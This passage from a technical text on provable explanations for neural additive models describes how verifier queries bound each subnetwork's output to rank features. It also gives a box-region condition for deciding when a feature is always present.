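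Additive models are a more promising case, because each feature contributes to the score separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) studies those whose score is a constant $\beta_0$ plus the outputs of small neural networks $f_i$. Its method ranks the features in the same way as the earlier method for additive models. It uses verifier queries to bracket the lowest value of each small network, or the highest if the input is in class 0, until the brackets are narrow enough to rank the features. It then finds a smallest explanation of the input, using a number of further queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

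The same kind of computation would answer a question about a region. Suppose the region is a box, the model returns class 1 when the score is at least 0, and $f_i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ within the box. If the replacement values also stay within the box, feature $i$ is always present exactly when

$$\beta_0+u_i+\sum_{j\ne i}l_j\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta_0+l_i+\sum_{j\ne i}u_j<0.$$

The first condition means that feature $i$ can produce class 1 even when all the other features count against that class as much as possible, and the second means the same for class 0. Both conditions follow from the definitions, and checking them requires only the lowest and highest values of each small network, not a second copy of the whole model. The one-sided certificate misses no cases here because the values that lower and raise the score most are the same for every input. In an ordinary network,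 these values can depend on all the other features.
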